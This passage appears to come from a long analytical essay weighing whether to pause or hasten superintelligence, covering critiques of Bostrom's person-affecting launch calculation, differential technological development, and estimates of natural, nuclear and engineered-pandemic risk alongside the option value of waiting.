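In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's focus on people now alive very uncharacteristic, given Bostrom's earlier work on the distant future. Häggström calls the passage that sets future people aside a "deniability clause", because Bostrom could use it to disown the reckless policies that his calculations seem to support. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first.

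In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He also pointed out that governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. For example, governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries.

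Even a modest concern for later generations makes a large difference to the choice of launch date. In the example with a 50% starting risk, the best date for people now alive gives them about 910 more years on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. So although the person-affecting view gives a precise launch date, living people would lose fairly little if the launch came a decade later.

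### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. One critic argues that the simple test then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second choice monstrous. Yet the first seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, because the survivors in the second could rebuild.

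Bostrom replied that the simple test shows when a launch would increase life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. His later models add considerations that the test ignores, but the critic's point applies to those models too. Launching at a 19% risk would be equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people so that everyone else could live much longer.

Bostrom also suggested two moral differences between the cases. Killing a random part of the population might be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results were the same. A lottery that kills some people and spares others also creates great inequality, which matters to some egalitarians. The first difference may excuse a government that merely fails to stop a launch, but it does little to excuse those who carry one out. The second difference is real, but it would be strange to prefer a risk to everyone's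 life only because, if everyone died, no one would be worse off than anyone else.

Jones mentions the same problem. In his model, the death of 10% of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view could lower the acceptable risk.

### Preferences and consent

Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures mostly people's well-being and leaves out much of what they want. Bostrom acknowledges that old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks young people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels this out. This comparison includes only concern for people now alive. Häggström expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life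 of 1,000 years. He gives no survey evidence, but if he is right, launching at a much higher risk for people's own good would be an extreme form of paternalism.

The comparison with surgery highlights the lack of consent, because a heart patient normally chooses the operation and risks only their own life. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks might be too much. He would ask for at least a solid majority of the world's population. A defender of Bostrom could answer that sick people have not consented to a halt either, and that some of them will die because of it. This is a serious objection, but a halt leaves them with an illness they already had, while a launch would expose billions of healthy people to a new danger.

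Other critics question Bostrom's assumptions about success and failure. He treats failure as death, but a badly designed or misused superintelligence might keep people alive in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk under the simple test would be only about 49%. Bostrom also assumes that everyone would receive the longer life. If only half of them did, the limit for the average person would still be about 94%, but the other half would have risked their lives without benefiting.

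## The case for slowing some technologies and speeding others

Most arguments about halting or hurrying technology concern its overall pace, but a government could also speed some kinds of work and slow others. For example, it could fund better vaccines and restrict research that would help people engineer plagues. The case for doing this is that the order of inventions matters more than the overall pace. If someone finds a cheap way to make new diseases, a society is much safer if it can already detect and treat them within days than if it learns to do so afterward.

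In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg imagines better orders for past inventions. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks earlier vaccines would have prevented the great pandemics in the Americas, though this assumes people there would have received them. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements away from Earth by the time it could fight a nuclear war. Sandberg considers the order of many inventions largely accidental, because they develop slowly and independently of one another.

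### A ban on one kind of machine

Kurzweil opposed Joy's broad bans but supported narrow ones, an approach he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His main example is a Foresight Institute guideline that asks nanotechnologists not to build devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment, but allows the rest of the field to continue.

Kurzweil also suggested banning machines that carry the instructions for copying themselves. In the "Broadcast Architecture", a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine must get those instructions from a secure central server, so an escaped machine could not multiply unless the server sent them. Kurzweil acknowledged that this is impossible for living things, which carry their instructions in their DNA, though he hoped that nanotechnology might eventually replace DNA.

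A ban this narrow would sacrifice little because few people have a legitimate use for a machine that replicates in the wild, and Sandberg finds that bans work better when few people want the technology. But most of the knowledge needed to build the banned machine would remain in legal use, and someone who wanted a weapon could build it without the link to the server. Kurzweil therefore also called for regulators, surveillance and defenses tailored to each technology.

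### Differential technological development

Bostrom named this combination of restraint and defense "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper, which Michael Nielsen quotes at length in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how quickly technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. His principle is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

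Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. House locks are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. Similarly, an imperfect ban may delay a dangerous technology until a defense is ready, which is all the principle requires. But such a ban would not be enough for a self-replicating weapon that could kill everyone after a single breach.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea into advice for governments and research funders. It distinguishes risk-increasing technologies from three kinds that reduce risk. If coal power is the risk-increasing technology, carbon capture is a safety technology, because it modifies the power plant to do less harm. A sea wall is a defensive technology, because it protects people without changing the plant. Solar power is a substitute, because it provides the same electricity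 with less risk. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach and discusses halting risk-increasing technologies as well as delaying them.

### How unbalanced acceleration can be fatal

In the simplest growth model, speeding up all technology together reduces cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a short example to show how badly this can fail if only some technologies speed up. Let the hazard rate be

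h = A × x

where A is the level of risky technology, and x is the vulnerability that remains after protective policies and tools have done their work. (This x is not the share of consumption in their main model.) Protection improves on a fixed schedule, x = 1/(1 + t)², whatever happens to A. Risky technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k. If k is less than 1, the cumulative risk is

∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1 − k)

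which is finite, so humanity may survive indefinitely. Now suppose risky technology speeds up, so that its exponent rises to some k̃ greater than 1. The cumulative risk becomes

∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k̃−2) dt = ∞

and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

In the second case, the hazard rate might still fall every year, but too slowly to keep the total risk finite. Suppose k = 0.5 and k̃ = 1.5, and divide the future into periods, each four times as long as the one before. With the slower technology, the hazard rate falls to an eighth of its level from one period to the next. Each period therefore adds half as much risk as the previous one, and the total stays finite, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. With the faster technology, the hazard rate only halves while the period quadruples in length, so each period adds twice as much risk as the last and the total grows without limit.

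If both paths begin with a hazard of 1% a year, humanity has about a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely on the slower path. On the faster path, it has about an 83% chance of surviving for a century, a 54% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and a 14% chance of surviving for 10,000.

If x falls as 1/(1 + t)^m in this example, indefinite survival is possible only when m is greater than k + 1. A society with k = 1.5 and m = 2 fails this condition, but could meet it by slowing risky technology to k = 0.5 or speeding up protection to m = 3. Either change produces the same hazard rate in every year.

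The result assumes that protection does not increase with the danger. If a government tightens its safety policy as risky technology advances, faster growth can make people safer, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model. Nielsen suggests that markets respond well to dangers that harm customers immediately and visibly. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets are bad at dealing with harm that is distant, hard to measure or spread across many people. Existential risk has all three features, so it seems unwise to count on protection keeping up by itself.

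Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

### Speeding up only the defenses

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, focuses mainly on protection in a program he calls "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. Haig's report *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto* gives the full name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin, quoted in Unchained, objects that too many plans on both sides of the AI debate would give a small group "extreme and opaque power". The fields listed for his 2024 talk *The d/acc Vision* include defense against biological threats, computer security, decentralized AI and "public epistemics", meaning tools that help people work out together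 what is true.

In early 2026, Buterin applied the program to his plans for AI and Ethereum. According to Erdscribe, he argued that limits on people's attention had held back decentralized decision-making, and that large language models could make it practical by extending human judgment. The aim is for technology to distribute power as well as advance faster. On February 19, 2026, he criticized a developer's AI agent. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his warning against "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs.

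D/acc has a large practical advantage, since anyone can start building defenses without first getting rivals to agree to a ban. But it relies on increasing m without changing k, so it succeeds only if defenses can outpace the dangers. Decentralizing tools makes them harder for a tyrant to seize, but it also gives more people the means to attack if the tools can be used that way.

### Research that serves both vaccines and weapons

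Pathogen research is a hard case for slowing some technologies and speeding others. Suppose a laboratory works out which mutations would let an animal virus spread between people. Vaccine makers could prepare for those strains and health agencies could watch for them, but an attacker could use the same findings to create one.

Bostrom considered developments that help offense and defense equally to be neutral for security, except for work by countries that "we identify as responsible". The formula for the risk from misuse, h = N × q × (1 − d), gives one way to define "equally". If an experiment's findings double N, the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, they are neutral only if they also halve 1 − d, the share of attacks that get through. Defenses that already stop 90% of attacks would have to stop 95%, while defenses that stop only 10% would have to stop 55%, a much larger improvement.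 An experiment that would be acceptable in a well-defended world may therefore be reckless in a poorly defended one.

Even findings that are neutral in the long run may be dangerous at first. An attacker can start work as soon as the results are public, while a vaccine has to go through design, trials and manufacture. If the vaccine takes five years, the hazard rate from this source is twice as high during that time.

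Supporters of differential development can reply that much of the protection, such as air filters and wastewater monitoring, does not require the dangerous knowledge. A government could postpone the study of mutations until it had paid for these measures and put them in place. This is probably the best answer for the most dangerous experiments, but if the virus acquired the mutations naturally during the delay, vaccine makers would be less prepared.

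Vaccines can also help an attacker. Nielsen points out that attackers could vaccinate their own side before releasing a disease, much as invaders with considerable immunity to smallpox supposedly infected native populations on purpose. He still thinks vaccines clearly reduce risk overall. A vaccine available to everyone would remove the attacker's advantage.

### Telling the two kinds apart

Other technologies are harder to classify. Reagan's missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts argued that it would make a nuclear first strike more tempting to the United States, which would have less to fear from retaliation. Missiles that can survive a first strike are terrible weapons, but their purpose is to deter anyone from starting a war. Nielsen finds that well-informed people often call the same technology obviously defensive or obviously offensive, which suggests that they disagree about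 how people will use it.

Bostrom's 2002 paper illustrates the difficulty of choosing which technologies to promote. It lists superintelligence among those most worth promoting, partly because it would shorten the interval between the first destructive nanobots and adequate defenses. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence as risk-reducing. He also objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

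Early judgments are also difficult because, as Sandberg argues from the "Collingridge dilemma", the people affected by a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most. Sandbrink and colleagues answer that foresight and control over timing are each "sometimes viable", and that their approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. For example, nobody has to predict the harm from fossil fuels to replace them with low-emission energy now. This answer is convincing for damage that builds up slowly, but it does not help with a technology that could destroy humanity the first time someone uses it.

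Nielsen would have several independent groups regularly assess each line of work. Engineers might also be able to build the distinction into a technology. The forum post *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether some technologies could operate only when used for defense. Merkle's server applies a similar idea to replication.

### Keeping them apart in practice

People may agree that a technology is dangerous but be unable to slow it without also slowing related technologies that offer protection. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* quotes an older warning that invention is "hardly separable from underlying scientific inquiry". It responds that nobody has to slow science, because people can work on goals other than speeding it up. Moving money into protective work avoids having to police ideas, but others can still fund the dangerous work.

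Protective research can also advance dangerous technology. Nielsen has argued that some work on AI alignment and safety plausibly sped up progress toward superintelligence. AI companies often say that they must build better systems to learn how to align them. If so, some of the protective research cannot be done until those systems exist.

A government may sometimes be able to slow a technology at a bottleneck. The Dutch company ASML has a near monopoly on the advanced machines that print computer chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China since 2018. Several people in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead was surprisingly hard to replicate, and he thinks replicating it might take well over a decade. But the same chips can run programs that design vaccines or weapons, so controlling them mainly affects who advances and how fast.

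It may be easier to put safety research before development within a single AI laboratory. In Gan's model, a laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, only later. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use the difference for more safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its risk limit and deadline, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

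### When the approach becomes a halt, or a race

Gan's plan begins with a pause in capability research, which must be longer if safety research is less productive. To meet the risk limit, safety knowledge must cut the final model's hazard by a factor of about 57. With all computing power devoted to safety, this takes at least 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes. At half that productivity, it takes about 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months allowed for all of development. If safety research achieved nothing, the laboratory could meet the risk limit only by never building the final model.

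Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example similarly implies that risky technology can hardly advance if m is only slightly above 1, because k must then be close to zero. If m is 1 or less, freezing risky technology is not enough, and people would have to dismantle some of the risky technology they already have. Differential development also becomes a halt when nobody can separate the dangerous part of a field from the rest. If a defense is achievable but a single breach would be fatal, differential development requires a complete pause until the defense is ready.

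The best way to improve protection may be to speed up all technologies, not just selected ones, if protection depends on progress in almost every field, as Kurzweil thought medicine did, or if richer societies reliably buy more safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner lean this way. They recommend measures against existential risk today only if the measures are well targeted and do little to slow broad technological progress. This still leaves room for a narrow ban like Kurzweil's.

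A looser use of the principle can lead to the same conclusion. Almost any powerful technology would help against some danger, so its developers can nearly always call it protective. Nielsen has doubts about Bostrom's list, but he has gradually come to think it at least plausible that differential development will require superintelligence. People who accept the principle could therefore want to speed up superintelligence or halt it, depending on whether they expect it to help defenders or attackers more.

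## How much danger accumulates while technology stands still

The calculations so far have mostly used a background hazard of either 1 in 870,000 a year or 0.1% a year, and their results depend heavily on which is closer to the truth. The lower figure is based on evidence about natural dangers alone. The higher one is a rough figure from an economic model, and it includes dangers that people have created, such as nuclear war, for which there is much less evidence.

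### What humanity's survival implies about natural risk

Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can measure its extinction rate directly, and any list of known natural dangers might be incomplete. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead bounded the rate using how long humanity has survived, assuming the yearly risk was constant. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in 500 million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, surviving that long would be unlikely but plausible, with a 10% chance. The researchers calculated bounds for several starting dates, using both a loose threshold of one in ten for the chance of survival and a strict one of one in a million.

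| Where the record starts | Length of record | Loose bound on the yearly rate | Strict bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| An older, less clearly modern fossil in Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The familiar 1 in 870,000 therefore combines the loosest threshold with the longest record, which makes it the most optimistic of the six.

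Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result. If natural disasters had wiped out the people on nearly every planet like ours, those on the few remaining planets would still look back on a long history without extinction. To estimate this bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a step to the model, such as the invention of language or science, that a species must reach before it can study its own past. If the timing of that step is largely random, the bias is small, because the survivors in a very dangerous world would mostly be those that reached the step early and so had a short history behind them. At an extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, a typical survivor would look back on only about 1,000 years. In the simplest version of the model, correcting for the bias weakens the loose bound by less than a factor of two and the strict bound by about a fifth.

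The bias becomes severe only if science almost never develops in less than about 200,000 years, because every species able to ask the question would then have a long record, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Making art is a much earlier step than developing carbon dating, but the example shows that the timing of such steps can vary a great deal.

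The lifespans of other species provide a separate check. The typical hominin species (one on the human branch of the apes) lasted about 620,000 years according to the fossils, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the record. The highest estimated extinction rate for mammals is one extinction per 560,000 years for each species. That is well within most of the bounds but exceeds the most optimistic one, 1 in 870,000 per year, so relying on that bound means also assuming that humans are hardier than the average mammal. They probably are, since they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

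The bounds apply only to dangers that have not grown. Natural disease may have, since an outbreak that once would have died out locally could now travel the world by plane. The bounds also leave out a permanent collapse of civilization. People have farmed for about 10,000 years without one, which by the same method supports only a loose bound of about 1 in 4,300 a year.

### Asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions

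Estimating the known natural dangers one at a time gives a similar answer. Ord's estimates, discussed in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanic eruptions, the same for natural pandemics, 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, and 1 in a billion for stellar explosions. Scientists can estimate how often most of these events occur, but Ord relies largely on his own judgment about whether one would end humanity. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* repeats his warning that the numbers are right only to an order of magnitude.

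Existing telescopes have already lowered the estimated risk from asteroids. Astronomers know of four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometers across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, and they think they have found them all. They have found about 95% of the roughly 920 that measure between 1 and 10 kilometers. In an average century, the chance that a 10-kilometer asteroid hits the Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million. Because none of the known asteroids of that size will hit in the next hundred years, the chance for this century is at most a hundredth of that.

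According to Ord, all the proposed methods of deflecting asteroids are for smaller ones, which would cause local disasters. An asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass, so it is a thousand times harder to push off course. Large comets are even harder to deflect, because they come from the outer solar system and arrive faster and with less warning.

A supervolcanic eruption, one that throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of rock, has about a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a given century. Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 implies that only about one such eruption in fifty would be an existential catastrophe. The main danger is that dust high in the atmosphere would block sunlight and ruin harvests. People survived the enormous eruption at Toba, Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. Nobody has watched the build-up to a supervolcanic eruption, so geologists might detect moving magma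 without knowing whether an eruption was a year or a century away. There is also no proven way to stop one. Stellar explosions can't be stopped either, but no nearby star seems close to exploding.

If technology stopped today, humanity could see some natural dangers coming but prevent very few of them. That limitation would matter only over a very long time. Even if Ord's estimates are several times too low, natural dangers give little reason to reject a pause of a few decades.

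### Nuclear war

Dangers that people have created are much more likely to strike, but most of them would probably leave survivors. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and left any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Societies have also recovered from terrible losses. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans without ending European civilization. Hiroshima had more inhabitants in 1955 than before the atomic bomb, although the rest of Japan helped it rebuild, and a world in ruins would have no outside help.

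The chance of nuclear war is hard to estimate because great powers have avoided one so far, sometimes narrowly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds at "somewhere between one out of three and even". In the podcast *The precipice*, Ord describes how the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships during the crisis. The flotilla's commander happened to be on board and talked him out of it.

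The decades of peace since then are weaker evidence than they look. In the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill cites political scientist Bear Braumoeller's calculation that a 2% chance of a major war breaking out each year would still leave about a 25% chance of 70 years without one.

Estimates of the death toll from a full-scale nuclear war differ by a factor of about a hundred. MacAskill cites one of 51 million for a war between Russia and NATO, while others exceed five billion. Much of the difference depends on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and shorten growing seasons. Climate modelers disagree about how severe it would be. Even in a nuclear winter, some countries might be able to feed themselves. Australia, for example, produces about six times as many calories as its people consume.

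Ord guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war, and he puts the existential risk from one at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. This figure would follow if such a war had a 1% chance of starting each year and a 0.1% chance of being an existential catastrophe if it did, for a combined risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. We can estimate the 1% partly from history, but history tells us almost nothing about the 0.1%. If the chance that a war would be an existential catastrophe were 1% instead, the risk over a century would also be about 1%.

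Ord thinks the nuclear danger has grown since he made his estimate. In *The Precipice Revisited*, in early 2024, he pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the coming expiry of the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the loss of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace. He still knew of no scientific pathway by which the arsenals of that time could cause human extinction, but he expected them to grow.

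### Engineered pandemics

Ord puts the chance that engineered pandemics cause an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 30, more than 300 times his estimate for natural pandemics. Natural selection favors germs that spread, and killing the host often makes it harder for them to spread. Someone designing a weapon could aim directly at killing people, and a cult might even try to kill everyone.

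Forecasters have been less pessimistic. In his notes, MacAskill combined the answers to three questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site: whether a disaster would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, whether engineered organisms would be the main cause, and whether more than 95% of people would die. In November 2021, the combined chance was 0.6%, less than a fifth of Ord's figure. This includes disasters short of extinction, since up to 5% of people could survive. At today's population, that would be about 400 million people, roughly as many as lived on Earth several centuries ago. Neither Ord's figure nor the Metaculus one has much data behind it, and Metaculus users rarely get to learn from their mistakes about events like this.

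The evidence about laboratory accidents is better. MacAskill thinks that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens plausibly have one accidental infection a year for every 250 full-time workers. In 2007, the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British research site through a badly maintained pipe. The laboratory regained its license after repairs, and the virus leaked again two weeks later. But most escapes infect few people, and Ord doubts that even a pathogen scientists deliberately made more infectious would be likely to kill everyone, because it would still resemble its wild relatives. So we can't infer much about the risk of extinction from a high rate of accidents.

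Ord also expects much of the danger to come from biotechnology that is still immature. If the field stopped where it is now, the existential risk would be lower than 1 in 30, but nobody has a good estimate of how much lower.

### Survival over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years

Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change (another 1 in 1,000) and natural dangers add up to about 0.2% per century, or 1 in 45,000 a year. Including all of his estimate for engineered pandemics raises the total to about 3.6% per century, or 0.036% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 0.1% a year is nearly three times as high. The table shows what three of these rates would mean if they stayed constant.

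| Background hazard | What it represents | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 a year | The lowest bound on natural risk | 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 45,000 a year | Ord's estimates without engineered pandemics | 99.8% | 97.8% | 80% |
| 0.1% a year | Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |

If the annual risk is 1 in 45,000, a 50-year pause adds about a tenth of a percentage point of risk, compared with almost five points if the annual risk is 0.1%. Over 10,000 years, survival is probable at the lower rate, but catastrophe is nearly certain at the higher one. Including engineered pandemics at Ord's full estimate would make the chance of survival about 70% over 1,000 years and only 3% over 10,000.

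When it is unclear which hazard rate is right, averaging the rates understates humanity's chance of surviving a very long halt. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1 in 870,000 a year. The average is about 0.05%, and at that rate humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the actual chance is about 49%, because humanity would almost certainly survive if the lower rate were right.

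### MacAskill's case against stagnation

In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill argues that civilization could get stuck at an unsustainable level of technology, where it can make engineered plagues but cannot defend against them. Each year at that level would add to the risk, and people would keep burning fuels they cannot replace. When progress resumed, humanity would still face all the dangers of the technologies ahead, so MacAskill calls the risk from stagnation "purely additive."

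He thought there was a 35% chance of stagnation this century, even if nobody chose it. By his estimate, research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 just to keep productivity growing at about the same rate, and there will eventually be fewer potential researchers if the world's population shrinks. He also thought the stagnation could last a very long time. A 90% chance of two centuries and a 10% chance of 10,000 years gives an average of more than 1,000 years.

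That average makes stagnation look more dangerous than it is. At a hazard of 0.036% a year, a stagnation certain to last 1,180 years would carry about a 35% risk of catastrophe. A 90% chance of 200 years and a 10% chance of 10,000 years has the same average length but carries only about a 16% risk. Most of the years in that average come from the 10,000-year stagnation, which humanity would probably not survive.

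Other forecasters have put the chance of stagnation this century at around 5%, mainly because they expect AI to speed up research, and AI progress since 2022 has strengthened their case. On the group blog Crooked Timber, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* interprets part of MacAskill's argument as assuming that stagnation is inevitable, though he puts the chance at only 35%. These disputes are about whether progress will stall by itself. Anyone who proposes a deliberate halt still has to answer MacAskill's point about how much danger would build up during it.

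His argument about resources is weaker for a halt that began today. Coal matters because survivors of a collapse might need it to industrialize again, and the easiest coal to reach lies near the surface. The surface reserves remaining in 2010 held about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than people got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. Depending on the region, they might last 50 to 300 years, and MacAskill thinks they will probably last longer. If they ran out during a long halt, a collapse that humanity might otherwise have recovered from could become permanent.

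But people could stop burning most of that coal without inventing anything new. MacAskill notes that France and Sweden nearly eliminated fossil fuels from their electricity supply with nuclear reactors designed in the 1970s. Steel and cement are harder to make without fossil fuels, and he is unsure how soon clean fuels for them will become cheap. A society that halted all technological development would have to pay the higher price or do without, whereas a halt limited to AI or pathogen research would let engineers keep working on cheaper clean fuels.

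### Whether the hazard would stay the same

If governments kept making the world safer during a halt, the total risk could stay small. Suppose the annual risk started at 0.1% and halved every 50 years. The total risk would never exceed about 7%, leaving humanity about a 93% chance of surviving indefinitely.

Some dangers have already fallen in this way. The world's stock of nuclear warheads declined for decades after 1986, partly because of treaties. Institutions could also improve a great deal. In 2020, the treaty organization responsible for preventing biological weapons had four employees and a smaller budget than the average McDonald's restaurant, so even a modest increase in funding would transform it.

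Wider use of existing defenses might help more than any treaty. Ord observes that COVID-19 spread surprisingly little on planes, largely because of their ventilation and filters, and that schools and offices could install similar systems. Laboratories can already sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which would let doctors identify a new virus without knowing what to look for. These measures work against both natural and engineered germs, and they require little of the public. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, MacAskill was especially hopeful about far-UVC, a narrow band of ultraviolet light that might kill germs in occupied rooms. But it was at a very early stage, so a halt to all technology could have stopped it before it was ready.

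We have less reason to expect governments to act. Ord had thought a pandemic would frighten them into spending heavily on defense against the next one, but he found the response disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. The arms control that reduced nuclear arsenals has also weakened. Institutions that reduce risk can decay during a halt as well as improve.

The danger from misuse could rise quickly even without new discoveries, because existing knowledge would keep spreading. Suppose this hazard starts at 1 in 100,000 a year and the number of people able to cause a catastrophe doubles every ten years. After a century the hazard would be about 1% a year, and the total risk over the century would be about 14%, compared with 0.1% if the number of people had stayed the same. Such growth cannot continue forever, but it could greatly increase the risk during a pause of several decades.

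AI may speed this up by teaching people skills that would otherwise take years to learn. Longterm Wiki reports a survey in which experts estimated that AI capabilities raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Very few epidemics would threaten humanity's survival, but a fivefold increase in attempts or accidents would also raise the chance of the worst ones. Existing models would stay in use during a halt, so governments that wanted to keep the hazard from rising would also have to restrict access to the most dangerous biological knowledge or install defenses faster than that knowledge spread.

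## What waiting teaches, and what the option to wait is worth

Most of the calculations so far fix the length of a pause in advance. But people who wait may find out how dangerous the technology is and can then change their plans. This makes waiting more valuable than a simple comparison of risks suggests. Economists studying decisions to destroy natural areas worked out this extra value in the 1970s.

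### The value of deciding later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a natural area if nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam either now or in ten years. By then, the dam will be worth 6, and the untouched valley will be worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. If the government has to decide now, the dam is the better choice, because the valley is worth only 5 on average. If it can wait until it learns the valley's value, it will build the dam only if the valley is worthless, so it will get 6 half the time and 10 the other half, or 8 on average. The extra 2 is the option value of waiting,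 so flooding the valley now makes sense only if having the dam ten years sooner is worth more than 2.

In general,

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where A and B are the later values of the two choices, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that this quantity is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk. Someone who learns something can always ignore it, so at worst the knowledge is useless. Fisher also shows that it equals the value of a company's right to postpone an investment, which resembles a financial option to buy a share later at a fixed price.

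The OECD gives three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, a choice that nobody can undo, and an opportunity to learn more. A pause in developing a technology therefore has option value only if people learn something while they wait, act on it, and can still make the choice they postponed. The valley stays intact while the government waits, but humanity faces a background hazard during a pause, so the option value has to exceed the harm from that hazard.

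### A pause that reveals a fatal flaw

Suppose a technology is safe with probability 0.8 and otherwise kills everyone. A pause adds a 1% risk of some other catastrophe, but it reveals which case holds. If the technology is fatal, engineers can repair it half the time. Otherwise people leave it unbuilt, in a world worth 5% of the full future. The pause is then worth

0.99 × (0.8 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.896

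or about 0.90, compared with 0.80 for launching now. The table shows where the gain comes from.

| Policy | Value, as a share of the full future |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.800 |
| Pause, learn nothing, then launch | 0.792 |
| Pause and learn whether it is fatal, with no repair possible | 0.802 |
| Pause, learn whether it is fatal, and repair half the fatal cases | 0.896 |

Almost all the gain comes from repairs. A warning that leads only to abandoning the technology is worth little here, because the world without it is worth so little. If repair were impossible, launching would be best unless the chance of safety fell below 5%. A test result that lowered that chance from 80% to 40% would have no value, because it would not change the decision. If the world without the technology were worth half the full future, a warning without repair would raise the value of the pause to about 0.89.

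The pause in the example would still be worthwhile with far less reliable information. A test that caught only 8% of fatal flaws, and never rejected a safe design, would offset the 1% background risk. With perfect information, the pause would be worthwhile at a background risk of up to 11.6%. That risk would take about 123 years to accumulate at a hazard of 0.1% a year, or about 12 years at 1% a year. But a chance of around 11% that the pause never ended would cancel the gain.

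### Whether people can learn without going ahead

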